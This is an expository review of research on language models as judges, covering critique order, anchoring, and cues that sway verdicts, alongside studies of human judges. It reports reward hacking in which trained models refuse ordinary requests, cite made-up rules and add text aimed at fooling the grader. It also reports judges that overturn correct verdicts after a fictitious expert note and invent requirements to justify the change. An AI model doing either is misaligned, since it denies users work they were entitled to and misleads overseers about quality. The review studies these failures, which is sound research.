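Katz and Zamir tested whether requiring reasons changes language models' legal decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including some judges. The six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions in cases where a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances. Requiring reasons and showing precedents each had little effect on the models' decisions and more effect on people's.

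The models may have already followed the law so consistently that writing reasons could not make them follow it much more often. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the law. People tended to balance the two. By contrast, most of the Chinese judges who decided the motorcycle case before writing departed from the law, so writing could change many more decisions.

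The models did become somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for one of the parties, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own. Changing the wording of the task therefore shifted their decisions, while requiring reasons did not. One explanation is that the models take their view of the case from the instructions and then repeat it in their reasons. Legal realists similarly argued that judges decide on a hunch and justify it afterwards, but here the hunch would come from whoever wrote the prompt.

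Katz and Zamir deliberately chose cases with no demonstrably correct answer, so their experiments don't measure accuracy. In *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes assessing such systems on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. The models in these experiments varied much less from one decision to the next than people did, so they would do well on consistency, whether or not anyone thought their decisions were right.

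### Judges that train other models

Training a model on an evaluator's judgements is a harder test of the evaluator than a benchmark, because the model will drift towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Liu and colleagues compared judges with and without reasoning in this role. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as correct. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used the results to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They trained some to output only the score. They trained others to imitate the large judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

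The judges that reasoned were moderately better graders. In a version of the experiment that used pairs of answers, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the large judge's choices 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Before training, the figures were 79.8% and 85.0%, so training the small judge to match the large judge's choices raised agreement about twice as much as reasoning did.

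Liu and colleagues then used the judges that score single answers to train three other models on general user requests. Training with judges that didn't reason led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. The trained models' scores from their own judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while the large judge's scores for the same answers eventually fell. Using larger non-reasoning judges for training delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When the training judges reasoned, the large judge's scores also kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

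Agreement on a fixed test did not reliably predict which judges would produce models that the large judge continued to rate highly. The best 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned did produce such models, and it scored 89.3 for agreement. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, but had rubrics written by the large judge, did not produce such models, even though it scored 89.7.

Reasoning alone was also not enough. Two 4-billion-parameter judges that wrote reasons had nearly the same agreement, 85.9 for one that had learned from the large judge's reasoning and 85.1 for one that had developed its own through reinforcement learning. But models trained with the second judge went back to reward hacking. Judges that had learned from shorter versions of the large judge's reasoning also gave worse results.

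Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one of the most successful models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that all of them used much the same trick. The model declined the user's request, cited a rule it had made up, and added text assuring the grader that declining was the right response. One user, for example, asked for an essay on good habits and didn't get one. The large judge, which reasons at length before every score, rated such answers very highly. This finding weakens what otherwise looks like strong support for written reasons in the experiment.

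GPT-4.1 did no better as the judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, this small model beat the baseline model's answers about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. Its win rate on the benchmark's hard prompts was only 39%. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, reached 86% on the hard prompts and nearly equalled o3. It also relied on text aimed at the grader, including extra requirements that GPT-4.1 treated as the user's own. The strategy worked less well for models that Liu and colleagues trained from two Qwen models, which scored lower on Arena-Hard.

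So the judges' reasoning led to answers that two stronger graders marked higher but that were useless to the person asking. By imitating the large judge's reasoning, the small judges may have picked up its errors along with its standards. A model that learned to fool a small judge would then have learned to fool the large one too. A judge without that training would have made errors the large judge didn't share, which would explain why the large judge could detect answers that exploited them. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still failed to catch it.

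## When an error in the critique carries into the verdict

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to take a painkiller, and the reply includes "take one tablet with your evening meal". An evaluator must decide whether the reply meets the criterion "tells the patient to take the tablets with food". If it gives only a verdict, it passes the reply with probability 0.8. If it writes a critique first, it usually quotes the words about the evening meal and then passes the reply with probability 0.95. But sometimes it writes "The response never mentions food", and the probability of a pass drops to 0.05.

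The evening meal is still in the input, but the model now computes its verdict from the false sentence as well. Missing a flaw in the critique can also lead to a wrong verdict. If the reply recommended twice the safe dose and the critique called the dosing advice clear and complete, that praise would make a passing safety verdict more likely.

Psychologists call a similar effect in people anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the UN. They estimated 25% if a wheel of fortune had just shown 10, and 45% if it had shown 65. When a judge anchors on its critique, an error in the critique shifts the verdict too. But the number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, whereas a critique is supposed to guide the verdict. Making the verdict independent of the critique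 would prevent anchoring, but then writing the critique would not improve the verdict.

The harm therefore depends on how often the critiques are wrong. With the invented numbers above, writing a critique helps if the false sentence appears in fewer than one critique in six, and hurts if it appears more often. The harm should be greatest with weak judges, since they make more mistakes in their critiques.

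### Three formats and two judges

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compares the three formats using judges that grade answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, and the judge assesses one criterion per call. Its output has one field for an explanation and another for the verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion. The critique-first judge fills in the explanation before the verdict, the verdict-first judge does the reverse, and the verdict-only judge leaves the explanation empty. The researchers tested each format with two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion).

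They used the verdicts as rewards to train two small models to answer such questions. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained models on two medical and two scientific tests. That makes 16 settings, and the verdict-first judge produced the best model in 12 of them, including two ties. With the smaller judge it came top in all eight settings, but with the larger one in only four of eight. Averaging the four tests gives these scores out of 100:

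| Judge | Model it trained | Critique-first | Verdict-only | Verdict-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 41.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| 20 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| 20 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |

Many differences on single tests are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On one medical test, for example, the smaller judge's Qwen3 model scored 26.1 with verdict-first and 26.0 with critique-first, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. The clearest gain came on a science test, where the smaller judge's Qwen2.5 model went from 30.2 to 34.6 and neither score varied by more than 0.3.

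The researchers repeated the comparison using 7-billion-parameter models as both the judge and the model in training. Verdict-first beat critique-first on three of the four tests, and they conclude that it remains generally preferable. But it won each of those three by less than one point and lost the fourth by 3.5 points, and its average was the lowest of the three formats.

To measure accuracy, the researchers collected answers from the training runs and used the majority vote of three stronger models as the reference label. Verdict-first was the most accurate format in five of the eight combinations of judge, trained model and subject. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the three voting models and also scored the trained models, so any systematic errors it makes can affect both sets of results.

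The verdict-first judges were more lenient than the critique-first judges, giving credit more often both where it was deserved and where it wasn't. Whether leniency improves accuracy depends on how many of the answers deserve to pass. Suppose it raises a judge's accuracy from 80% to 88% on answers that deserve to pass, and lowers it from 80% to 70% on answers that deserve to fail. Overall accuracy then rises from 80% to 82.6% if 70% of the answers deserve to pass, but falls to 77.2% if only 40% do.

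### How much anchoring can explain

The researchers suggest anchoring as "one possible explanation" for the advantage of giving the verdict first. A less capable judge may write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. They didn't test this, but some of their results fit. The advantage is largest for the smaller judge. That judge is also more lenient when it gives the verdict first, which makes sense if its usual mistake is a false objection, such as "The response never mentions food". If it had mostly been missing flaws, giving the verdict first should have made it better at failing bad answers, but it got worse.

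Another result points the same way. The smaller judge gave two answers to the same question identical rewards less often with critique-first than with verdict-first, for both trained models and in both subjects. In science, the widest gap was 26% of pairs tied with critique-first versus 34% with verdict-first. GRPO learns from differences in reward, so critique-first should have given the models more to learn from. The models trained with it still did worse, perhaps because some of those differences came from false objections that the judge happened to raise against one answer and not another.

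The agreement between critiques and verdicts is harder to explain by anchoring. GPT-OSS-120B checked whether each critique supported its verdict, and verdict-first judges did better than critique-first judges in seven of eight comparisons. Verdict-first judges can fit the critique to the verdict, so their good results are unsurprising. But if critiques strongly influenced the verdicts that followed, critique-first judges should have done very well too.

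The verdict-only judges provide a better test of anchoring, because they write no critique to anchor on. If anchoring were the whole explanation, verdict-only and verdict-first judges should have trained equally good models. With the smaller judge, models trained with verdict-first judging scored an average of 1.8 points higher than those trained with critique-first judging. Dropping the critique added 0.8 points, and asking for one after the verdict added the other 1.0. Anchoring can therefore explain at most 0.8 points, all from the Qwen2.5 model, since dropping the critique made no difference on average for the Qwen3 model.

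The verdict-first and verdict-only outputs both start with the verdict field, so only the prompt differs when the model computes the verdict. One prompt asks for a brief justification and the other forbids any reasoning. The remaining 1.0 points must come from that instruction or from chance, and chance is a serious possibility with differences this small.

### Does expecting to explain help?

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, encountered the same puzzle with an early version of ChatGPT. They had it rate news summaries and replies in conversations, averaged 20 ratings of each text, and measured how well the averages correlated with people's ratings. The figures below are averages over the four qualities, such as coherence, that it rated in each kind of text.

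| What the prompt asked for | Summaries | Conversation replies |
|---|---|---|
| A score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| A rating, with no limit on the form of the answer | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Neither order was clearly better, but both beat asking for a score alone. Chiang and Lee suggest that when ChatGPT has to explain a rating, it tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ratings.

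The second row of the table makes that less convincing. When ChatGPT could answer in any form, it still mostly gave a bare number, yet its ratings matched people's better than when the prompt allowed only a score. For conversation replies, the improvement was as large as the one from asking for an explanation after the score. So the words "score only" may have made the ratings worse, and any other wording might have helped.

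Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, found that asking for reasons after the score had no consistent effect on the score. They had four OpenAI models score sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 when it wrote only a score and 3.26 when it had to add reasons afterwards. When a later version had to add reasons, its average rose from 6.74 to 7.69 with one prompt and fell from 8.18 to 7.55 with another.

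People who expect to be held to account can rehearse their reasons before deciding, but a model that answers immediately cannot. Even among people, the effect varies. The prospect of an appeal improved accuracy in Feess and Sarel's experiment, but having student readers made no difference to Liu's judges. Asking a model for reasons can still change its verdict, because the request is part of the input and models may have learned to associate such requests with more careful grading. An experimenter could test this by asking for an explanation, stopping the model after the verdict, and varying who the prompt says will read the explanation.

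### Stricter after writing

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect from the order itself. When the earlier GPT-4 gave its reasons before the score, its average score for the same dialogues rose from 3.26 to 5.34, where higher is worse. The researchers had told it to give the number of issues more weight than their impact, and when the reasons come first, the listed issues are already in the model's input when it computes the score. When the researchers removed this instruction and their other special rules, the differences between formats shrank. The later GPT-4 scored about the same in either order. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate.

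The smaller judge in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* was also stricter when it wrote first. So were the Chinese judges in Liu's motorcycle case, who ordered the rider to pay in full about twice as often if they wrote their reasons before deciding. The two experiments seem to favour opposite orders because they measured that strictness against different standards. The law required the harsh result in Liu's case, whereas the small AI judge was stricter about criteria that three stronger models often judged the answers to have met.

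The quality of the reasons probably also differs. A professional judge is unlikely to misstate a clear rule on compensation when writing about it, whereas a model with 3 billion parameters may well overlook the evening meal. Writing reasons could also correct for the judges' sympathy for the rider, but a model's immediate verdict on whether a reply mentions food has no obvious bias of that kind.

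Other comparisons of whether to put the reasons or the rating first have had conflicting results. In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024), writing the analysis before the rating gave better results on 85% of the measures. Ratings that came first didn't always match the reasons that followed, the opposite of the later finding on agreement between critiques and verdicts. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) reports that models' answers to the same question could change when they had to answer before reasoning, and proposes using such contradictions to test models.

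Larger models may be less sensitive to the format. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes a judge with 397 billion parameters that classified conversations by the opinion a chatbot expressed. When the researchers changed the prompt to require evidence and a rationale before the verdict, 275 of 299 verdicts stayed the same. Some of the other 24 may have changed only because a model's output can vary from run to run.

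Giving the verdict first can cause a different problem when a judge chooses between two responses. Villuri and colleagues found that three Qwen3 judges didn't open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs unless forced to. When forced to choose immediately on those pairs, the judges mostly picked whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses reversed 90% of those forced choices, compared with 48% of the choices the judges made after writing. The rubric experiment avoided this problem because its judges graded one answer at a time.

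### Changing the reasons and watching the verdict

The direct way to measure anchoring is to change one claim in a judge's critique and have the judge give its verdict again. If replacing a correct sentence with "The response never mentions food" changes the verdict from pass to fail, the false objection caused the failure. Several experiments come close to this.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) compared reward models that had the same starting model but were trained on comparisons with critiques from different language models. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting point, accuracy without critiques was 64% on harder chat, 60% on safety and 55% on reasoning. Critiques by a weak chat model lowered these to 49%, 39% and 43%. Critiques by Command R+, a much stronger model, raised harder chat and reasoning to 70% each and left safety unchanged. On ordinary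 chat, though, the weak model's critiques gave the best result, 57% against 20% without critiques. Bad critiques can clearly do harm, but the reward models' training also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one false sentence on one verdict.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its judges check the values an agent enters when using a software tool, such as the ID of a car to rent. The researchers placed the correct value in a list of eight entries, either where the judge could see it or just past the point where the input was cut off. A wrong value stayed visible in both cases.

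When the correct value was visible, the four judges scored a correct value above a wrong one between 92% and almost 100% of the time. When it was hidden, that fell to between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. When the correct value was compared only with the wrong value the judges could see, they scored the correct one higher just 27% to 40% of the time, so they were favoring the wrong value because it was visible rather than simply becoming uncertain.

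Ma and colleagues also had a separate model write a reference that stated the expected value and where it came from. With a correct reference, the judges scored the correct value higher more than 98% of the time, even when its source was hidden. When the researchers put a different value in the reference, the judges tended to follow it, even if it favoured a wrong answer. The same reliance on input text therefore produced both the large gain and the errors.

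Some judges were easier to mislead than others. In another test, Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values and added passages from the agent's history in which those values appeared. Three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the values, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, accepted only two. These judges gave their scores immediately, with no chance to notice a mistake, and the reference was somebody else's text. A judge might trust its own critique more or less than it trusts such a reference.

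Experiments on reasoning in general have gone further with editing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts models' responses to a planted error into three types. In one example, the researchers replaced a correct step about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy, with the claim that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus. The model could ignore the false step and carry on reasoning correctly about mitochondria, correct it openly, or follow it to the wrong answer, which is the only response that would count as anchoring.

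Such experiments can easily exaggerate how much the reasons matter. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct working for mathematics problems, followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. One with 14 billion did so in 30%, and one with 32 billion in about 1%. In a related test on a 3-billion-parameter model, errors in the last third of the working cut accuracy by 76 points when that part included the stated answer, but by 4 points when Garcia removed it.

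Many critiques end with a sentence such as "Overall, Response B is better". If an experimenter edits that sentence, a small judge's verdict may change to match almost every time, but the experimenter would learn very little about whether the judge relied on the objections before it. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that restating the relevant facts hardly changed how often their judges accepted a correct default value, whereas a reference that stated the conclusion raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%.

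Editing a model's reasons can also make them look less important than they are. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models' reasoning in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote had almost no effect on what the models did, often because they didn't fit the surrounding text and the models ignored them. Replacements that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects. A judge that ignores a planted objection might therefore still follow a false objection of its own.

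The judge's confidence may also matter. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model already confident of an answer may do better to return to it than to follow a mistake in its reasoning. If so, anchoring should be worst on close comparisons, where the judge has little confidence in either answer to outweigh a false objection. This is still a conjecture about judges, but researchers could test it by having a judge write many critiques of the same response, regenerating only the sentence that contains the error, removing any sentence that states the verdict, and comparing close cases with easy ones.

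Judges can sometimes recognise in a separate call what they failed to act on in the first. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had four judges check claims against evidence and allowed them to answer that the evidence conflicted. On 150 claims with evidence on both sides, they still answered "supported" or "refuted" between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked them in a fresh call whether the evidence was two-sided. The two judges that gave usable results recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. The fresh call removed whatever the judge had written the first time, but it also asked a more pointed question, which may be why the judges did better.

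## Reasons written to fit the verdict

An evaluator can also reach a verdict for one reason and then give different ones in its critique. A reader will seldom notice, because a critique written to fit a verdict can be accurate and well argued. Researchers therefore test for this indirectly, by varying a cue, or information that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as who wrote a response or what an earlier reviewer thought of it. If the verdict changes, they check whether the evaluator mentions the cue in its reasons. If it doesn't, the reasons are incomplete, and if it also presents something else as decisive, they are a rationalization.

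Researchers studying human judges have to compare groups, so they can't tell which individuals the cue swayed. But they can give a model the same item with and without the cue and see whether its verdict changes.

### What judges leave out

In the best-known study of judges, Spamann and Klöhn found that a defendant's irrelevant traits swayed verdicts but never appeared in the written reasons. In their 2016 experiment, 32 American federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether he could be guilty of aiding the atrocities if he had not aimed his help specifically at them. Some judges read about an unsympathetic Serb and others about a sympathetic Croat. This difference was legally irrelevant, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions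 differed by 45 percentage points.

The experiment also varied a weak precedent. Law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's traits, but it had no detectable effect on the decisions. The judges wrote about it anyway, often claiming to follow it. Their reasons therefore featured a consideration that had no measurable influence and omitted one that had a large influence. (With only 32 judges, a modest effect of the precedent could have gone unnoticed.)

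Later experiments make it less clear how often sympathy sways judges. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), 91 elite American law students decided the same kind of case and, unlike the judges, followed the law rather than their sympathies. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, a preregistered experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions. Perhaps a war crimes defendant's background stirs stronger feelings than a motorist's, or perhaps the first sample of judges was unusual.

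In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave the war crimes appeal to 48 judges in Zhejiang, each with one of three precedents. Two of the precedents were weak. The strong one was the tribunal's real decision to acquit the same defendant, with the names and some facts changed. Of the 38 judges given a weak precedent, 32 upheld the conviction, compared with 4 of the 10 given the strong one. On average, the judges spent about three minutes reading the precedent and less than one reading the statute. Only 14 of the 48 mentioned the precedent in their reasons, but its effect on the decisions of the other 34 was about the same.

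China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite earlier decisions, apart from a small number of official Guiding Cases, so a judge who follows a precedent without mentioning it may be obeying that rule. The omission misleads anyone who wants to know how the judge decided, but it doesn't show an improper influence. The precedent's effect on decisions is also uncertain, since only ten judges saw the strong precedent. *Judges in the Lab* (2021), which tested 299 judges in seven countries including China, could barely detect an effect of precedent.

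Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments with serving Chinese judges to see how they justify decisions after something improper has influenced them. The judges interpreted legal standards and concepts to suit the result, adjusted which law applied, asserted or denied that one event had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

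All of these are also ordinary legal arguments. In the case of Ms Long, who drove into the robbers who had taken her handbag, a judge put off by her bribe could write that the force was out of proportion to the loss, or that she should have foreseen a death. A judge who had never heard of the bribe could sincerely write the same. Even a close reader could not tell the two opinions apart, because the bias lies in which of several respectable arguments the judge chose.

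Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a court in Shenzhen where judges now normally make an initial decision, have a language model generate reasoning to support it, and then revise the text. The judges can still change their minds while revising, but Liu's earlier experiment found that having somebody else write the reasons reinforced judges' biases.

### Labels on equally good summaries

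*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) applied the test to five small AI judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a language model wrote both summaries in each pair as paraphrases of the same content, so neither should have been better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

The judges saw each pair of summaries under four conditions. One had no labels. In the condition the paper calls "true", the labels attributed Summary 1 to a language model and Summary 2 to older software that builds summaries by extracting sentences, although the second label was false for these pairs. In the "flipped" condition, the labels were meant to be reversed. In the placebo condition, the labels looked credible but carried no information.

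An ordinary prompt asked which summary was better and why. A criteria prompt told the judge to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. Averaged over the five judges, the verdicts in 1,000 comparisons per condition came out like this:

| Labels | Ordinary prompt: Summary 1 | Ordinary prompt: Summary 2 | Criteria prompt: Summary 1 | Criteria prompt: Summary 2 | Criteria prompt: tie |
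|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 14% | 9% | 76% |
| True | 92% | 8% | 79% | 7% | 14% |
| Flipped | 86% | 14% | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Placebo | 76% | 24% | 58% | 26% | 16% |

Both prompts allowed a tie, but the judges never declared one with the ordinary prompt. With the criteria prompt and no labels, they recognised about three quarters of the pairs as ties. Adding labels to the same summaries made them miss most of the ties.

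It is less clear that the judges were responding to the content of the labels. If they had preferred whichever summary was credited to a language model, swapping the labels should have reversed their choices, but they still chose Summary 1 almost as often. With the ordinary prompt, two of the judges chose it in all 1,000 comparisons under both sets of labels. Tapwal and colleagues describe this result in one place as a preference for the side the label favoured and in another as a shift away from it. Perhaps having any labels made the judges more willing to pick a winner, and something else, such as the numbering, determined which one they picked. Irrelevant information would still have influenced the judges, but not because they favoured AI-written text.

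To measure the shift in verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues start with the verdict F that a label favours, the opposite verdict O, and a tie T. The shift towards F is the rise in its share when labels appear, with any fall counted as zero:

S_F = max(0, P(F | labels) − P(F | no labels))

They calculate S_O and S_T in the same way and combine the three into an anchoring ratio:

A = S_F / (S_F + S_O + S_T)

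For Mistral-7B with the ordinary prompt and true labels, the share choosing Summary 1 rose from 55% to 100%, so S_F is 0.45 and the ratio is 1.00. A rise from 55% to 56% would also give a ratio of 1.00, provided that no other verdict gained. When a judge never declares ties, one verdict can gain only what the other loses, so any change gives a ratio of either 0 or 1, which doesn't measure the size of the shift. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With the criteria prompt, the ratios were high, at 0.90 to 0.97, although S_F was only 0.09 to 0.14.

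For explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the comparisons in which flipped labels left the verdict unchanged, and measured how far the explanation moved. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated

d = (1 − cos(e₁, e₂)) / 2

where e₁ and e₂ represent the explanations with and without labels. The cosine is 1 for texts with the same meaning and around 0 for unrelated ones, so d runs from 0 to 1 and unrelated texts should score about 0.5. The reported averages are 0.75 to 0.81. Taken literally, that would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries less alike than two texts chosen at random, which is hard to believe. Under the padding test the distances were a more plausible 0.14 to 0.28. The label figures may come from a different formula than the published one.

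Even a reliable distance measure would show only that the explanation had changed. A second measure shows whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. It was highest for Mistral, at about 0.43, and no more than 0.10 for three of the five judges, so most explanations did not lean towards the favoured label. Neither measure shows whether the judge mentioned the label as a reason, which one would need to know before calling the explanation a rationalization.

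The order of the output matters too. The criteria prompt sounds like a critique-first design, but its prescribed format is verdict-first, with two to four sentences of explanation afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show that writing out reasons made the judges more suggestible, even though the labels moved more verdicts with the criteria prompt than with the ordinary one. It used one deterministic run per comparison and reports no confidence intervals. With shifts of 40 points or more over 1,000 comparisons, sampling error is a small worry, but small differences between judges or prompts mean little. (A third prompt, which made judges fix their evidence before scoring, nearly eliminated the shifts.)

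### A false note from an expert

Small models that only read text may be easy to sway because they can't check anything. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested larger judges that could run code, query databases and open the files an AI agent had worked on. The judges decided whether the agent had completed its task. Deterministic checks supplied the reference labels.

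Each judge assessed every item three times, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. It then assessed the item three more times with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The expert was fictitious. The table shows what happened to the verdicts that were initially correct, and what each judge's accuracy would be if the added sentence always pointed to the wrong answer.

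| Judge | Correct verdicts without a note | Overturned by a false note | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy if notes always mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 747 | 287 (38%) | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 731 | 78 (11%) | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 707 | 169 (24%) | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 691 | 196 (28%) | 70.5% | 50.5% |

The judge that was most accurate without a note was the least accurate with one. The paper reports a loss of up to 40% of correct verdicts, which is consistent with the overall figure for Opus, but the rates for particular judges and sets of tasks range from 3% to 77%. The 77% figure is based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet may have been less affected partly because it had done most of the work under review, and a model may be less likely to mark its own work as a failure.

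With a much weaker note, in which the reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the work and thought that the agent "might not have fully completed the task", 8% of correct verdicts still changed. Part of that may be chance, because a judge that was right by two votes to one could easily reach the opposite verdict on three fresh runs. But the confident note changed 26% in the matched comparison.

Brown and colleagues then varied the wording for Sonnet. They gave it failed runs and a list of possible error types to mark as present. When a note asserted that the errors were there, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 22% to 24% when the note only asked it to check for them. Attributing the assertion to a domain expert had about twice the effect of attributing it to an earlier AI judge (80% against 38%), and "definitely" had nearly three times the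 effect of "possibly". Nobody had established which errors were really present, so these figures measure only how much Sonnet changed its answers.

Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. If a colleague who knows the field has looked at the same work and is sure it failed, a judge should become less confident that it succeeded, and these judges had no way of knowing that the expert didn't exist. Notes that contradicted a wrong verdict also corrected some errors. When Brown and colleagues counted these together with notes that contradicted a correct verdict, Sonnet ended at 75.1%, almost where it started, although Opus still fell to 62.3%. The case for deferring is strongest when the evidence is unclear, and much weaker when the judge has just counted the rows in a database and found them all there.

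### Right reasons, wrong verdict

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, Sonnet checked the database, found all 200 records and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the false note, it ran much the same checks and found the same 200 records. It wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the run as a failure.

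Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. They had three language models compare each overturned verdict with the same judge's work on the item without the note, and took the majority vote on the cause. Over-trust accounted for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. In the rest, the judge made up evidence or a requirement, or it stopped investigating as soon as it found something that agreed with the note. The two open-weight judges' errors were spread more evenly across the three causes.

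In the database case, the reasons are accurate but the verdict contradicts them. This is almost the reverse of the legal realists' hunch, where the reasons are suspect but agree with the decision. The critique also openly includes the factor that changed the verdict. The word "fail" alone would mislead a reader, who could quickly spot the problem by reading the critique. An agency decision that contradicted the agency's own account of the evidence in this way would fail the *State Farm* test.

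It also means that a correct critique doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, because the expert's note is still in the input. In the database case, a false sentence in the input led to a wrong verdict despite a true critique. In the painkiller example, the false sentence was in the critique, and it overrode a true one in the chatbot's reply.

Sonnet was less frank in another case that the researchers classed as over-trust. An agent had to identify five East Asian stringed instruments in the Metropolitan Museum in New York. It called one of them a huqin, while the museum calls it an erhu, which is a type of huqin. Without a note, Sonnet considered this a minor inaccuracy and passed the answer. When told in a note that an expert had found the work incomplete, Sonnet looked up the same facts, called the identification "factually incorrect" and failed the answer, giving the instrument's name as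 the reason. This is much closer to rationalization. Liu and Li found the same technique in Chinese judges, who stretched or narrowed a standard to fit the result they wanted.

Brown and colleagues recognise this as a form of over-trust but don't count it separately. The 67% and 75% are therefore upper limits on how often the Claude judges simply set aside their own conclusions. Some of the made-up evidence is even plainer rationalization. In one task, the agent had to supply three distinct, non-empty macros (recorded sequences of editing commands), and it did. The judge that had seen the note guessed that the earlier reviewer had objected to two of the macros as trivial. It then marked the agent down for failing a requirement that was not in the task, that macros be meaningful.

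The classification is approximate. Three people independently labelled 97 harmful changes in ratings of task success, and by majority they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to poor investigation and 9% to fabricated support. The three-model panel agreed with them in 74% of cases but applied the fabrication label almost three times as often. Most of the other things the judges rated, such as the quality of an agent's reasoning, have no programmatic check, so the researchers could show that these ratings had changed but had weaker grounds for calling the changes harmful.

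The Claude judges were more likely to change a correct verdict when they had taken more investigative steps, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet, whereas the two open-weight judges were less likely to. The researchers didn't control the number of steps, so hard cases may have led to both longer investigations and more deference. A judge whose evidence contradicts an expert may also keep looking for what the expert saw, as the judge with the macros apparently did.

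### Whether the reasoning mentions the cue

Brown and colleagues don't report how often their judges cited the expert's note as a reason. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, measured this kind of disclosure in assistants answering questions, not in evaluators. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of what the user would prefer to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool.

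The researchers counted a model as disclosing the influence only if its reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than earlier tests, which asked only whether the reasoning mentioned the cue. A model can note once that the user is conservative, write a conservative answer and never connect the two. If C is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, then the share that follow it without saying so is

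U = C × (1 − V)

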